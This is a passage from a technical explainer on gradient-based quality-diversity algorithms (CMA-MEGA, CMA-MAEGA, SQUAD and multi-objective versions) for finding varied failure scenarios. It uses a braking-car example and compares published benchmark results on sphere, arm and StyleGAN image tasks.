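CMA-MEGA (Adam) changes only how the search point moves; the branches, the ranking and the Gaussian over coefficients work as before. It moves the point using Adam, an optimiser widely used to train neural networks. Adam keeps a running average of recent steps for each parameter and divides it by the typical size of that parameter's steps, so parameters with small but consistent slopes can move about as far as those with large slopes.

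In the braking example, the weighted step was (0.65, 0.54, −0.25). Adam's first update depends only on the signs of these numbers, so with the published learning rate of 0.002 it would move the search point by 0.002 m/s, 0.002 seconds and −0.002 metres. The sizes of the steps affect the updates only in later rounds, when Adam also uses the earlier steps to scale each update.

The plain and Adam versions performed almost equally well on the sphere, Rastrigin and arm tasks. Another task was to search for varied pictures of a face. The parameters were the inputs of an image generator, and a second network scored how well each picture matched a text description. The plain version filled 8.6% of the archive on this task, and the Adam version filled 30.7%. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suspect that the score was much steeper in some directions than in others, which makes a single learning rate hard to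 choose, but they did not test this. A real agent's score may well be just as uneven, so the Adam version is safer to try first.

### What the small Gaussian saves

CMA-MEGA's main advantage over CMA-ME is that it has much less to learn. With two measures, its covariance matrix has six distinct entries, however many parameters a scenario has. For an image generator with 9,216 parameters, CMA-ME's matrix would have 42 million, and *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* left CMA-ME out of that experiment because the matrix was too large. Learning also slows as the matrix grows. According to Hansen, the rate at which CMA-ES can safely update its covariance matrix falls roughly with the square of the number of dimensions. Going from three dimensions to a thousand therefore slows it by a factor of about 100,000.

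CMA-MEGA also computes fewer gradients than OMG-MEGA. With two measures and 36 branches, it needs three gradients per round, all at the search point. OMG-MEGA needs three for each of its 36 parents, or 108. For the face pictures, Fontaine and Nikolaidis judged that OMG-MEGA would take too much computation and did not run it.

Both savings again depend on having few measures. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* left CMA-MEGA out of its experiments partly because a round could require up to 196,608 measure gradients.

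The small Gaussian also has a disadvantage. CMA-ME learns a covariance matrix over all the parameters, and this matrix contains approximate information about curvature, meaning how the slopes change from place to place, whereas CMA-MEGA has only the slopes at one point. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore expect CMA-ME to do better on objectives that are extremely steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, provided there are few enough parameters for it to learn the matrix.

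### Failures that the gradients don't point to

Every branch in a round is the search point plus a mixture of the same k+1 gradients, one for the objective and one for each of the k measures. With one measure, all the branches lie in a plane, and with two, they lie in a three-dimensional slice of the parameter space, even if that space has a thousand dimensions. Adding more branches samples the slice more densely but doesn't reach points outside it.

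A round can miss some directions, as the braking car example shows. Suppose that, from the original search point, the speed rises by 1 m/s, the gap grows by 2.5 metres, and the delay falls by 0.05 seconds. The headway is still 2.5 seconds, and the car still stops almost exactly 5 metres short. This direction is perpendicular to both gradients, so no branch moves along it.

A different kind of crash lies far away in almost exactly that direction. A car travelling at 40 m/s with a half-second delay and a gap of 100 metres, also a headway of 2.5 seconds, overshoots by 20 metres because it is going too fast to stop. In the crash that the third branch found, which is in the same cell, the car travels at about 20 m/s and takes two seconds to react. An engineer would prevent the fast crash by limiting the speed and the slower one by shortening the delay. The fast crash would score 40 and replace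 the elite at 35.5, but none of the first round's branches move towards it.

Later rounds compute new gradients at new search points, so the plane tilts and may bring the fast crash within reach, but nothing directs the search toward it. The objective gradient shows only how to make the present scenario slightly worse, and the headway gradient does not help find another scenario with the same headway. Moving to a random elite may not help either, because CMA-MEGA starts from one scenario instead of a random batch, and all of its elites descend from that scenario through gradient steps.

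The benchmark formulas show how restrictive this can be. On the sphere and Rastrigin tasks, Fontaine and Nikolaidis started CMA-MEGA with all 1,000 parameters at zero. The 500 parameters behind each measure then have identical slopes, so every step changes them by the same amount and they stay equal. In effect, the search has two parameters to vary. This is ideal on the sphere task, because the best scenario in each cell has equal parameters within each half.

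On the Rastrigin task, the solution CMA-MEGA finds for a cell is often not the best one. Suppose a cell requires the parameters behind one measure to average half a unit above their best value. If every parameter is half a unit above, each is at the top of a ripple and adds a penalty of 20.25. If half were at the best value and half were one unit above it, the measure would be the same but the average penalty would be only 0.5. CMA-MEGA fills the cell but cannot find this better solution from its starting point. A random starting scenario would at least break the symmetry between the parameters.

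A tester who suspects that one cell covers several kinds of failure can add a measure that separates them. For the car, the obvious choice is speed. The archive could then keep both fast and slow crashes in separate cells, and the extra gradient would let branches move in every direction of the three-parameter space. But with hundreds of parameters, one more measure adds only one more direction, and the tester has to know which feature to add. Another approach is to move many scenarios at once, each using its own gradients. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes SQUAD, which does this without an archive.

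## Later ways of scoring progress: thresholds in cells and populations without cells

CMA-MEGA tends to leave a cell once the cell holds a good elite, because new scenarios there then count as little progress, or none if every crash gets the same score. In *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis keep the cells but compare new scenarios with a threshold lower than the elite's score. Two newer methods drop the cells and score a whole population of scenarios at once.

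### A threshold in each cell

CMA-MAEGA is CMA-MEGA with a different way of measuring improvement. Each cell e has an acceptance threshold tₑ, which starts at a minimum value, min_f, that is the same for all cells. A branch that scores f has the improvement Δ = f − tₑ, whether its cell is empty or occupied. If f is above the threshold, the branch enters the cell and the threshold moves part of the way towards its score:

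tₑ ← (1 − α)tₑ + αf

The *archive learning rate* α lies between 0 and 1. Branching, the search point's step and the CMA-ES update work as before.

Suppose the search finds five scenarios in a row that land in the same cell, each with an objective value of 100. CMA-MEGA credits them with 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. With α = 0.5 and a starting threshold of 0, CMA-MAEGA credits them with 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. The benchmark experiments mostly used α = 0.01, which would give the second scenario a credit of 99.

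In the braking example, this change moves one branch from last place to first. The search point scored 15. Two branches landed in new cells and scored 33.6 and 17.25, while the third landed in the search point's own cell and scored 35.5. CMA-MEGA ranked the third branch last. With α = 0.01 and min_f = 0, adding the search point to the archive raises its cell's threshold only to 0.15, so the third branch exceeds the threshold by 35.35 and ranks first. With the same weights as before, the search point moves to a scenario that scores about 33, compared with 28.7 under CMA-MEGA.

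A low threshold also lets a lower-scoring scenario replace a higher-scoring one. At α = 0.5, the scores of 15 and 35.5 would leave this cell's threshold at 21.5, so a later crash scoring 25 would replace the one scoring 35.5. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore keep the best scenario from each cell separately when they report results. A tester should do the same, or the final archive may lack the most severe failures the search found.

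### From pure climbing to pure exploration

At α = 0 the thresholds never move, and the search ranks branches by their failure score alone. The measure gradients then serve only as extra directions to search for a worse failure. At α = 1 the threshold of an occupied cell always equals its elite's score. If min_f is also a very large negative number, filling a new cell always ranks above improving an occupied one, as in CMA-MEGA.

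Between these extremes, the credit for a cell depends on how often the search has already found something there. If every scenario in a cell scores C, then after k visits the next one earns

Δ = (C − min_f)(1 − α)ᵏ

This formula explains how the search behaves when the objective is flat. Suppose every crash scores 100, min_f is 0 and α is 0.01. A crash gets a credit of 90.4 in a cell with 10 earlier visits and 60.5 in a cell with 50. The less visited cell always ranks higher, and CMA-ES uses only the ranking, so the search moves toward the least visited cells, just as it would if it ranked them by visit count. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove this for any α strictly between 0 and 1, provided min_f is below the constant score. A flat objective has no useful gradient, but the branches can still follow the measure gradients. CMA-MEGA can follow them too, but on a flat objective it gets no credit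 for reaching a cell it has already filled.

The same formula shows how long the search favours a severe failure over a milder one nearby. Suppose crashes in one cell score 80 and those in the next score 40. With α = 0.01 and min_f = 0, the two cells get equal credit once the first has had about 69 more visits than the second. With α = 0.1, the difference is about seven visits. Fontaine and Nikolaidis conjecture that the search will then spread evenly over the cells it has worked on before moving outwards, but they have proved this only for a constant objective.

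### Setting the floor and the learning rate

The starting threshold min_f sets the minimum score for entering the archive. In the braking example with 20 added to each score, a car that just touches the obstacle scores 20, so setting min_f to 20 would keep every near miss out of the archive. Branches that score below min_f are still ranked by score alone, so the search can move towards a crash, but the archive will not show how narrowly the car avoids one at the safer headways. If nothing in the first round scores high enough to enter the archive, the restart rule also has no elite to return to.

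A floor far below the usual scores causes less trouble. As the floor drops, the search spends less time on severe failures, but the change is gradual because the number of extra visits depends on a logarithm. In the example with scores of 80 and 40, lowering min_f from 0 to −80 reduces the extra visits from 69 to about 29.

The right α depends on the number of cells. Splitting each cell into four gives each new cell about a quarter of the visits, so each visit has to raise the threshold further. Fontaine and Nikolaidis derive the conversion from the old α₁ to the new α₂ as α₂ = 1 − (1 − α₁)ʳ, where r is the new number of cells divided by the old. Going from 100 × 100 to 200 × 200 cells changes an α of 0.01 to 0.0394. The derivation assumes a flat objective and visits spread evenly over the archive.

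When a simulator runs many tests in parallel and two branches land in the same cell, the cell's final threshold depends on which branch the program processes first. The two orders give thresholds that differ by α² times the gap between the branches' scores, which is negligible at α = 0.01 and large at α = 0.5. Fontaine and Nikolaidis propose a batch version of the rule that uses the average score of the accepted branches, which removes the dependence on order.

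Thresholds also fail to guide the search when a whole batch lands in one cell. All its branches then have essentially the same threshold, so if the objective is flat, their ranking doesn't show which direction to search. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (January 2026) replaces the table of thresholds with a neural network that takes measure values and returns a threshold, so two scenarios in the same cell can get different credit. Each round, the method trains the network on the scenarios just tested and on the centres of some empty cells, where the target is min_f. The published method samples scenarios with CMA-ES and uses no gradients of the test. Since the network affects only the ranking, it could in principle be used to rank CMA-MAEGA's branches too.

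### Scoring a population without cells

Even with thresholds, dividing the measure space into cells leaves the QD-score without a useful gradient with respect to the measures, even when the measures themselves have gradients. Moving a scenario within a cell does not change which cell it counts toward, and crossing a boundary changes it abruptly. CMA-MEGA and CMA-MAEGA work around this by trying different mixtures of the objective and measure gradients and learning from how the resulting scenarios rank.

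In December 2025, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis proposed a smooth replacement called *Soft QD*. They picture each scenario as a lamp in measure space, with a brightness equal to its score. The light fades with distance, and each point in the space counts only the brightest light that reaches it. Write bₙ for the list of measure values of scenario n, and fₙ for its score. The value at a point b is

v(b) = maxₙ fₙ exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²)

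where σ sets how far the light spreads. The *soft QD score* of the population is the integral of v over the whole measure space:

S = ∫ v(b) db

Adding a scenario never lowers S, and neither does raising a scenario's score while its measures stay the same. Simpler metrics lack this property. For example, adding a mild failure lowers a collection's average score. Each addition also contributes less to S as the collection grows, which is useful after a search. A tester who can examine only 50 failures by hand can pick them one at a time, always taking the one that adds most to S, and get at least 63% of the highest S possible with 50 failures. As σ shrinks towards zero, S becomes proportional to the ordinary QD-score on a grid fine enough to give every scenario its own cell.

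### SQUAD: attraction and repulsion

The integral is hard to compute, so Hedayatian and Nikolaidis maximise a lower bound on it. They start from an identity that writes the maximum of several numbers as their sum, minus the smaller number of every pair, plus the smallest of every three, and so on. Stopping after the pairs gives a value that is never too high. They then replace the smaller number of each pair with the geometric mean, which is at least as large, so the result is still a lower bound. Both remaining integrals have exact solutions. After dropping a constant factor and writing γ² for 8σ², they obtain

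S̃ = Σᵢ fᵢ − Σᵢ<ⱼ √(fᵢfⱼ) exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / γ²)

The SQUAD algorithm, short for "Soft QD Using Approximated Diversity", maximises this formula. The first sum pulls every scenario towards a worse failure, and the second pushes scenarios with similar measures apart. This push is stronger between severe failures than between mild ones, so mild failures can become more severe before they spread out. The square root requires scores of zero or more, as the QD-score does in practice.

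Two crashes from the braking example show the effect of γ. One scores 33.6 at a headway of 2.24 seconds and the other 35.5 at 2.48 seconds. With γ² = 1, the penalty for their similarity is about 32.6, so the pair is worth 36.5, barely more than the second crash alone. With γ² = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.1, so the pair is worth nearly the sum of the two scores. Raising γ therefore favours diversity over severity. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis varied γ² from 0.001 to 50 on the task of arranging circles to match a picture. As γ² grew, the solutions became more varied but worse on average.

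SQUAD still moves each scenario along a mixture of its objective and measure gradients, as CMA-MEGA does. The difference is that the formula supplies the gradient coefficients, so the search does not have to learn them. For scenario i, the coefficient on the objective gradient is

c₀ = 1 − ½ Σⱼ √(fⱼ/fᵢ) exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / γ²)

With γ² = 1, the crash at 2.24 seconds has coefficients of about 0.52 on the objective gradient and −15.7 on the headway gradient. It moves towards shorter headways, away from the neighbouring crash, whose headway coefficient is +15.7. These coefficients apply to the raw gradients, without the normalisation that OMG-MEGA and CMA-MEGA use.

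The formula becomes unreliable when scenarios are close together in measure space. Four identical scenarios that each score f should together score f, but the bound adds 4f and subtracts f for each of the six pairs, which leaves −2f. Each copy's objective coefficient is −0.5, so the step makes its failure milder. Exact copies also do not repel each other, because the repulsion is strongest at a distance of γ/√2 and falls to zero when two scenarios coincide. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis show that the error from ignoring groups of three or more shrinks as the scenarios spread out. The risk is greatest at the start of a run, since random scenarios tend to crowd together.

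### Running SQUAD

The search starts with N random scenarios and updates them in batches. For each scenario in the batch it does the following:

1. Find the K other scenarios with the most similar measures.
2. Compute the gradient of the formula, counting only repulsion from those neighbours.
3. Take a step with Adam, the optimiser in the second version of CMA-MEGA, and test the new scenario.

The default population of 1,024 scenarios has 523,776 pairs. With the default of 16 neighbours per scenario, the search considers 16,384 interactions per pass through the population. Ignoring distant scenarios makes little difference because the repulsion fades quickly with distance. Results on the circle task were similar with 4 to 32 neighbours, but with none, the population collapsed into near-copies.

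The derivation assumes that measures can take any value, but most real measures have limits. SQUAD therefore rescales each measure to lie between 0 and 1 and applies the logit transform, b′ = log(b/(1 − b)), which stretches the range to infinity in both directions. Repulsion can then push a scenario towards a limit without setting its target beyond that limit. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis found that SQUAD did much worse on the circle task without this step.

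The transform also changes what counts as evenly spread. If headways run from 0 to 4 seconds, the gap between 2 and 2.4 seconds becomes 0.41 after the transform, while the slightly smaller gap between 3.6 and 3.96 seconds becomes 2.4. An even spread on the transformed scale therefore places more scenarios near the limits than in the middle. A tester who cares most about ordinary headways would have to account for this when choosing the limits.

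### Quality diversity with thousands of objectives

*Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (February 2026) starts from the same picture of fading light but avoids the pairwise approximation. It places a large number of target points in measure space, for example 10,000, and treats each one as a separate objective. A scenario serves a target well if it scores highly and its measures are close to the target. For target t, the value of scenario n is

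fₙ exp(−‖t − bₙ‖² / γ²)

No single scenario can serve every target, so the search looks for a set of scenarios, much smaller than the set of targets, that together serve the targets well. The simplest version sums the best value at each target. This sum approximates the soft QD score as a sum over a grid approximates an integral. Four identical scenarios score the same as one, so crowding does not distort the score as it does in SQUAD. Scenarios spread out because unserved targets attract them, not because their neighbours repel them as in SQUAD. Here γ² corresponds to 2σ², so γ² = 0.25 gives the same spread of light as γ² = 1 in SQUAD.

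Another version, which uses *Tchebycheff scalarisation*, works on whichever target is furthest below its reference value. Ideally, the reference is the best value that any scenario could achieve for that target. Without a good reference, the search could keep working on a target that no failure can reach, since some combinations of features may be impossible or the agent may always handle them safely. The best achievable values are usually unknown in advance, so the search has to estimate them as it goes.

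Both versions need smoothing before gradients work well. If only the best scenario at each target counts, a scenario that is second best at every target gets no gradient and doesn't move. The smooth versions replace the maximum of the values a₁, a₂, … with μ log Σ exp(aₙ/μ), which gives every scenario some share of the gradient. With μ = 5, scenarios with values of 30 and 25 at a target get shares of 73% and 27%. The better scenario's share approaches 100% as μ approaches zero.

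The multi-objective view also guarantees that every scenario in the best possible set, under the sum or either smooth version, is *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other scenario serves one target better without serving another worse. A gradient search may stop at a poorer set, which the guarantee does not cover. A more practical benefit is that a tester can give each target its own weight in the sum, for instance giving more weight to headways that are common in traffic.

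The targets bring back some of the problems with high dimensions that Soft QD was meant to avoid. A regular grid of 10,000 targets allows 100 values per measure with two measures, but fewer than four with seven. SQUAD needs no such grid because it compares scenarios only with each other.

### What a tester has at the end

| | CMA-MAEGA | SQUAD | Multi-objective versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns credit | A score above the cell's threshold | High scores with measures far apart | A high score near a poorly served target |
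| What the search stores | An archive, a threshold per cell, a search point and a Gaussian over coefficients | The current population and Adam's running averages | A population, Adam's running averages and a list of targets |
| What the tester gets | The worst failure found in each filled cell, if saved separately | A fixed number of spread-out scenarios | A fixed number of scenarios and the best one for each target |

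The archive records where failure begins better than the soft score does. Suppose a mild failure scoring 10 lies one σ away from a severe one scoring 90. In an archive with a cell for each, the mild failure adds its full 10 to the QD-score. In the soft score it adds only about 1% of what it would add alone, because the severe failure's contribution is larger almost everywhere. SQUAD's approximation even subtracts about 16.5 for including it. The mild failure's objective coefficient is about −0.32, so the search pushes the two apart and tends to make the mild failure milder still. Mild failures may be more useful than severe ones to a tester who wants to know how much headway is enough.

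A population is more likely to find failures with different causes. SQUAD starts from many random scenarios, so some may lead to the fast crash described earlier and others to the crash caused by a slow reaction. These two crashes repel each other if they have the same headway, but both can stay in the population if their headways differ slightly, whereas a cell keeps only the higher-scoring crash. CMA-MAEGA can also run several search points that share an archive. The benchmark experiments used 15, but all started from the same scenario.

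SQUAD and the multi-objective versions return only the final population, so they can lose a severe failure if the search later changes the scenario that produced it. A tester can keep such failures by adding every tested scenario to an ordinary archive during the search. The archive would not influence the search, and it would also show which combinations of features the population never reached.

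## What the benchmark experiments show

The experiments that compare these algorithms use a small set of benchmark tasks, most of which Fontaine and Nikolaidis assembled in 2021. None of the tasks involves an agent or a search for failures, and a high score means a good solution rather than a severe failure. The gradients are also exact, because every score comes from a formula or a neural network that can be differentiated automatically. The results therefore show how much gradients help under better conditions than most testers will have.

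### The tasks

The *linear projection* tasks are the sphere and Rastrigin benchmarks from earlier sections. Random solutions cluster near the centre of the archive. To reach the edge, a search has to move all the parameters that determine a measure close to their limits at the same time. Rastrigin also has many local optima.

In the *arm* task, the search looks for many hand positions while keeping the joint angles as equal as possible. Random changes to the 1,000 joints move the hand, but they also make the angles uneven. The hand can reach only points inside a circle, so no method can fill more than about 80% of the square archive.

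The *image* task is the earlier search for varied pictures of a face. StyleGAN generates each picture from 512 numbers, and CLIP scores how well the picture matches a text. In the main 2021 experiment, the objective text was "Elon Musk with short hair", and the measures were the scores for "A person with red hair" and "A man with blue eyes". Gradients must pass back through both networks, and the scores may respond much more strongly to some changes in the input than to others. The search can also drift towards inputs that produce unrealistic faces. This task is the closest to a failure search, since a tester might also generate scenes with one network and score them with another.

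### A large lead in 2021

Each algorithm ran for 10,000 rounds of 36 new solutions, or about 360,000 tests. Fontaine and Nikolaidis repeated each run 20 times on the formula tasks and five times on the image task. The table gives average QD-scores divided by the number of cells. MAP-Elites (line) is a version of MAP-Elites that also moves solutions along the line between two elites.

| Method | Gradients used | Sphere | Rastrigin | Arm | Faces |
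|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | none | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 13.9 |
| MAP-Elites (line) | none | 12.2 | 8.1 | 33.5 | 16.5 |
| CMA-ME | none | 1.1 | 1.2 | 56.0 | 19.0 |
| OG-MAP-Elites (line) | objective | 15.0 | 6.1 | 59.7 | not run |
| OMG-MEGA | objective and measures | 71.6 | 55.9 | 44.1 | not run |
| CMA-MEGA | objective and measures | 75.3 | 62.5 | 74.2 | 5.4 |
| CMA-MEGA (Adam) | objective and measures | 75.3 | 62.6 | 73.8 | 21.8 |

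On the sphere task, CMA-MEGA came close to the highest possible score, which works out to about 75.4 from the benchmark's formulas. The maximum is below 100 because even the best solution in a cell far from the optimum scores low. The best derivative-free method, MAP-Elites (line), scored 12.2. Running it for a million rounds, with a hundred times as many tests as CMA-MEGA used, raised its score only to 34.7.

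On the arm task, using gradients did not guarantee a higher score. OMG-MEGA, which draws its gradient coefficients from a fixed Gaussian, scored 44.1, while CMA-ME scored 56.0 without gradients. CMA-MEGA, which learns its coefficients, scored 74.2. CMA-ME and MAP-Elites (line) each reached about 61.5 after a million rounds.

On the faces, the Adam variant of CMA-MEGA scored highest, at 21.8, and plain CMA-MEGA scored lowest, at 5.4. The two differ only in how they move the search point, but the gap between them is much wider than the Adam variant's 15% lead over CMA-ME. When the objective was to resemble Beyoncé and the measures were a child and long blonde hair, the Adam variant scored 16.1 and the best derivative-free method scored 14.4.

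### Smaller tasks and a stronger rival in 2023

*Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* introduced a much stronger derivative-free method, CMA-MAE. It samples scenario parameters with CMA-ES, as CMA-ME does, but ranks them against the slowly rising thresholds that CMA-MAEGA uses. The paper also added a "plateau" task, which has the same measures as the sphere task but a constant objective when every parameter is within ±5.12.

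| Method | Gradients used | Sphere | Rastrigin | Plateau | Arm | StyleGAN | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | none | 41.6 | 31.4 | 47.1 | 71.4 | 12.9 | −937.0 |
| MAP-Elites (line) | none | 49.1 | 38.3 | 52.2 | 74.6 | 14.4 | −236.7 |
| CMA-ME | none | 36.5 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 75.8 | 14.0 | not run |
| CMA-MAE | none | 64.9 | 52.7 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 17.7 | not run |
| CMA-MEGA | objective and measures | 75.3 | 63.1 | 100.0 | 75.2 | 16.1 | 9.2 |
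| CMA-MAEGA | objective and measures | 75.4 | 63.1 | 100.0 | 79.3 | 16.2 | 11.5 |

MAP-Elites scored 41.6 on the sphere task here, compared with 1.0 in 2021. According to the paper's appendix, the difference comes from the experimental setup. The linear projection tasks now had 100 parameters instead of 1,000, and the arm had 100 joints. Each algorithm also ran 15 searches in parallel with a shared archive. Each search tested 36 solutions at a time, for a total of 5.4 million tests per algorithm.

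The extra tests account for little of the change, because in 2021 a million rounds (36 million tests) raised MAP-Elites only to 5.2 on the 1,000-parameter sphere. The number of parameters matters much more. In both papers, MAP-Elites added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every parameter. With 1,000 parameters, this typically shifts a measure by 11, about a fifth of a cell. With 100 parameters, the shift is only 3.5, but the archive is a tenth as wide, so this is about 70% of a cell. Random starting solutions also cover about three times as much of each measure's range with 100 parameters as with 1,000.

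The gradient methods' lead shrank partly because the tasks were smaller and partly because CMA-MAE is better than its predecessors. On the arm task, the smaller size alone erased the lead. CMA-ME scored 56.0 with 1,000 joints and 75.8 with 100, slightly above CMA-MEGA's 75.2. CMA-MAE and CMA-MAEGA, which add thresholds to these two methods, scored 79.0 and 79.3, close to the ceiling of about 80.

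On the sphere, CMA-ME scored only 36.5 even with 100 parameters, and CMA-MAE scored higher mostly because of its thresholds. It scored between 60 and 65 with archive learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, but only 37.0 with a rate of 1, about the same as CMA-ME. The paper's experiments did not include CMA-MAE on the 1,000-parameter versions, so they don't show how far it would have reduced the much larger 2021 lead.

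On the plateau benchmark, both gradient methods reached a perfect score of 100, while CMA-MAE scored 79.3, or 83.2 with its best learning rate. The objective is flat within the parameter limits, so the gradient methods' lead must come almost entirely from the measure gradients. These results are relevant to tests in which every crash gets the same score.

Perfect scores also make a benchmark less useful for comparing gradient methods. CMA-MAEGA outperformed CMA-MEGA on the sphere by a statistically significant margin, but the difference was less than 0.1 points and both were almost at the maximum score. The paper calls for harder problems because existing algorithms can solve many of these optimally.

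### Ill-conditioning and the image tasks

StyleGAN was the only task on which a derivative-free method beat both gradient methods. CMA-MAE scored 17.7, against 16.1 for CMA-MEGA and 16.2 for CMA-MAEGA. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* attributes the result to *ill-conditioning*, meaning the score curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The poor choice of step that held back plain CMA-MEGA in 2021 wasn't the cause, because this comparison, on the Beyoncé texts, used the Adam variant. Thresholds don't explain the result either, because CMA-MAEGA used the same threshold settings as CMA-MAE.

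A made-up example with two parameters shows why this hurts a gradient method. Suppose a solution loses 100x² + y² points, so x and y are both best at zero. At x = 1 and y = 1, both parameters are equally far from their best values, but the slopes are −200 and −2, so the gradient points almost entirely along x. With a learning rate of 0.005, one step brings x to zero but moves y only 1% of the way, and y needs about 460 steps to cover 99% of the distance. A larger rate would speed up y, but above 0.01 each step in x overshoots by more than the last.

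Only the measure gradients can change the step's direction, and they may not point in a direction that improves the objective. Normalising the gradient or learning a smaller objective coefficient does not change the step's direction.

CMA-MAE can instead adapt its Gaussian to the landscape, making it wide along y and narrow along x, so that it takes long steps where the score changes slowly and short steps where it changes fast. Adam achieves part of this by scaling each parameter separately, which works here because the steep and shallow directions line up with x and y. If the shallow direction ran diagonally, so that x and y had to change together, separate scaling would not find it, but a full covariance matrix could. Adam also does not help with the branches.

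This account fits both the Adam variant's large gain in 2021 and CMA-MAE's win in 2023. But neither paper measured how unevenly the scores curve, so the explanation is plausible but untested. Rescaling the parameters, as in the braking example, can reduce the simplest kind of ill-conditioning.

The StyleGAN2 task used a later version of the image generator, with many more inputs that were also better conditioned. The search varied all 9,216 numbers that control a picture at its different levels of detail, looking for pictures that resembled Tom Cruise at different ages and with different hair lengths. CMA-MEGA scored 9.2 and CMA-MAEGA 11.5, while both versions of MAP-Elites scored far below zero.

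The negative scores exaggerate the gap because they come from an unbounded penalty on inputs far from those that normally produce faces. MAP-Elites covered 4.5% of the archive and its line variant 8.8%, compared with 14.9% for CMA-MEGA and 18.6% for CMA-MAEGA.

CMA-MAE, the strongest derivative-free method elsewhere, could not be run on this task because its covariance matrix would have been too large. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis later tried Sep-CMA-MAE, a variant that learns one variance per parameter instead of the full matrix, and it scored slightly below zero on the same task. This suggests that the gradient methods' win wasn't just due to weak baselines. The result doesn't show whether the number of parameters or the better conditioning mattered more, since the task changed both at once, along with the penalty, the restart rule and how CLIP scored the pictures.

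### More measures

All the tasks so far have two measures. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared SQUAD, which moves a whole population without using cells, with other methods on versions of the Rastrigin task with 1,024 parameters and 4, 8 or 16 measures. They ran each method ten times.

One metric in the experiments is the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many distinct solutions a collection effectively contains. A collection of solutions with identical measures scores 1, regardless of its size. The scale depends on the number of measures, so the scores below are comparable only within a column. DNS is a derivative-free search that keeps a population without cells, and DNS-G adds steps along the objective gradient. GA-ME is MAP-Elites with objective-gradient steps.

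| Method | Gradients used | 4 measures | 8 measures | 16 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQUAD | objective and measures | 6.55 | 9.17 | 6.61 |
| CMA-MAEGA | objective and measures | 6.93 | 9.27 | 4.59 |
| CMA-MEGA | objective and measures | 7.61 | 7.58 | 3.73 |
| DNS-G | objective | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| GA-ME | objective | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| DNS | none | 1.63 | 1.67 | 1.69 |
| Sep-CMA-MAE | none | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.33 |

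The methods that use measure gradients did far better than the others in every column. Using the objective gradient alone did not increase diversity, and DNS-G's results were slightly less diverse than those of plain DNS.

Among the top three, CMA-MEGA and CMA-MAEGA did slightly better with four measures, and SQUAD did better with 16. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis attribute this to the archives, which had 10,000 cells in every version. That is equivalent to ten divisions per measure with four measures but fewer than two with 16, where the archive therefore gives little information about which solutions are new. SQUAD's lead is less certain on the QD-score, where CMA-MAEGA did not differ significantly from the best method with 8 or 16 measures. With 16, this was mainly because CMA-MAEGA's results varied so much between runs.

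Coverage becomes unreliable with this many measures. With 16, DNS filled 60.5% of the 512 evaluation cells, although its Vendi score was only 1.69. A small cluster of solutions near the centre can fall into many cells when the cells are this large. A tester with many measures should therefore check how far apart the failures are as well as how many cells they fill.

The circle-arranging task has 7,168 parameters and five measures, such as the average size of the circles and the harmony of their colours. SQUAD's QD-score was 5,086, compared with 4,606 for CMA-MAEGA and 3,566 for CMA-MEGA. CMA-MAEGA filled slightly more cells, but SQUAD's solutions matched the target painting better, averaging 83.4 out of 100 against 74.8. An archive keeps weak solutions if nothing better exists in their cells, so its average quality tends to be lower than that of a population that doesn't have to cover those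 regions.

SQUAD's largest leads were on two StyleGAN2 tasks: the Tom Cruise task from 2023 and a harder version with seven measures and the text "A photo of a detective from a noir film". The QD-scores below are in thousands and summed over 512 cells, so they are not on the same scale as the 2021 and 2023 scores.

| Method | Tom Cruise | Coverage | Detective | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQUAD | 13.41 | 32.4% | 2.55 | 6.0% |
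| CMA-MEGA | 8.70 | 19.7% | 0.27 | 0.6% |
| CMA-MAEGA | 6.82 | 15.9% | 0.39 | 0.9% |

The three methods found pictures of similar average quality and differed mostly in coverage. Even SQUAD filled only 6% of the cells in the harder task.

The setup may have favoured SQUAD. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tuned the other methods on the Rastrigin and circle tasks, but on the image tasks they used default settings from earlier work with smaller batches. SQUAD had a different repulsion setting for each image task. The runs were also short: SQUAD updated 256 solutions 175 times, or about 45,000 tests, and the other methods had roughly the same number. CMA-MAEGA lost to CMA-MEGA in these runs, but it had won in 2023, when runs on the same images lasted 10,000 rounds, so neither ranking on these tasks is settled. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* also reports results competitive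 with the leading methods.

### Which tasks gained from gradients

The number of parameters was the clearest predictor of CMA-MEGA's advantage over CMA-ME. The arm task gives the fairest comparison because both algorithms ran on it at two sizes. CMA-MEGA led by 18 points with 1,000 joints and trailed by less than one point with 100. The 100-joint runs, from 2023, also had more tests, which probably helped CMA-ME catch up, but a hundredfold increase in tests had added only 5.5 points to CMA-ME's score on the 1,000-joint arm.

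Parameter count alone doesn't explain the results. With 100 parameters, gradients added almost nothing on the arm but about 10 points on the sphere and 20 on the plateau. As in the earlier comparison with OG-MAP-Elites, the benefit seems to depend on how well noise alone can fill the archive.

The gains also depended on gradients of the measures. On the circle task, adding objective gradients to DNS raised its QD-score only from 1,128 to 1,148, far below the scores of the methods that used both kinds of gradient. A tester who can differentiate the failure score but not the measures should therefore expect much smaller gains than the headline results, except on tasks like the arm.

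Gradients seem to help less on ill-conditioned problems when there are few enough parameters for a derivative-free method to learn the curvature. StyleGAN's 512 inputs give a covariance matrix with about 131,000 distinct entries, which CMA-MAE could handle. The 25 numbers that Zhao and colleagues varied in their robot scenarios would need only 325, and at that size CMA-MAE is the method that a gradient-based search has to outperform.

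## Gradients through a learned surrogate of the test

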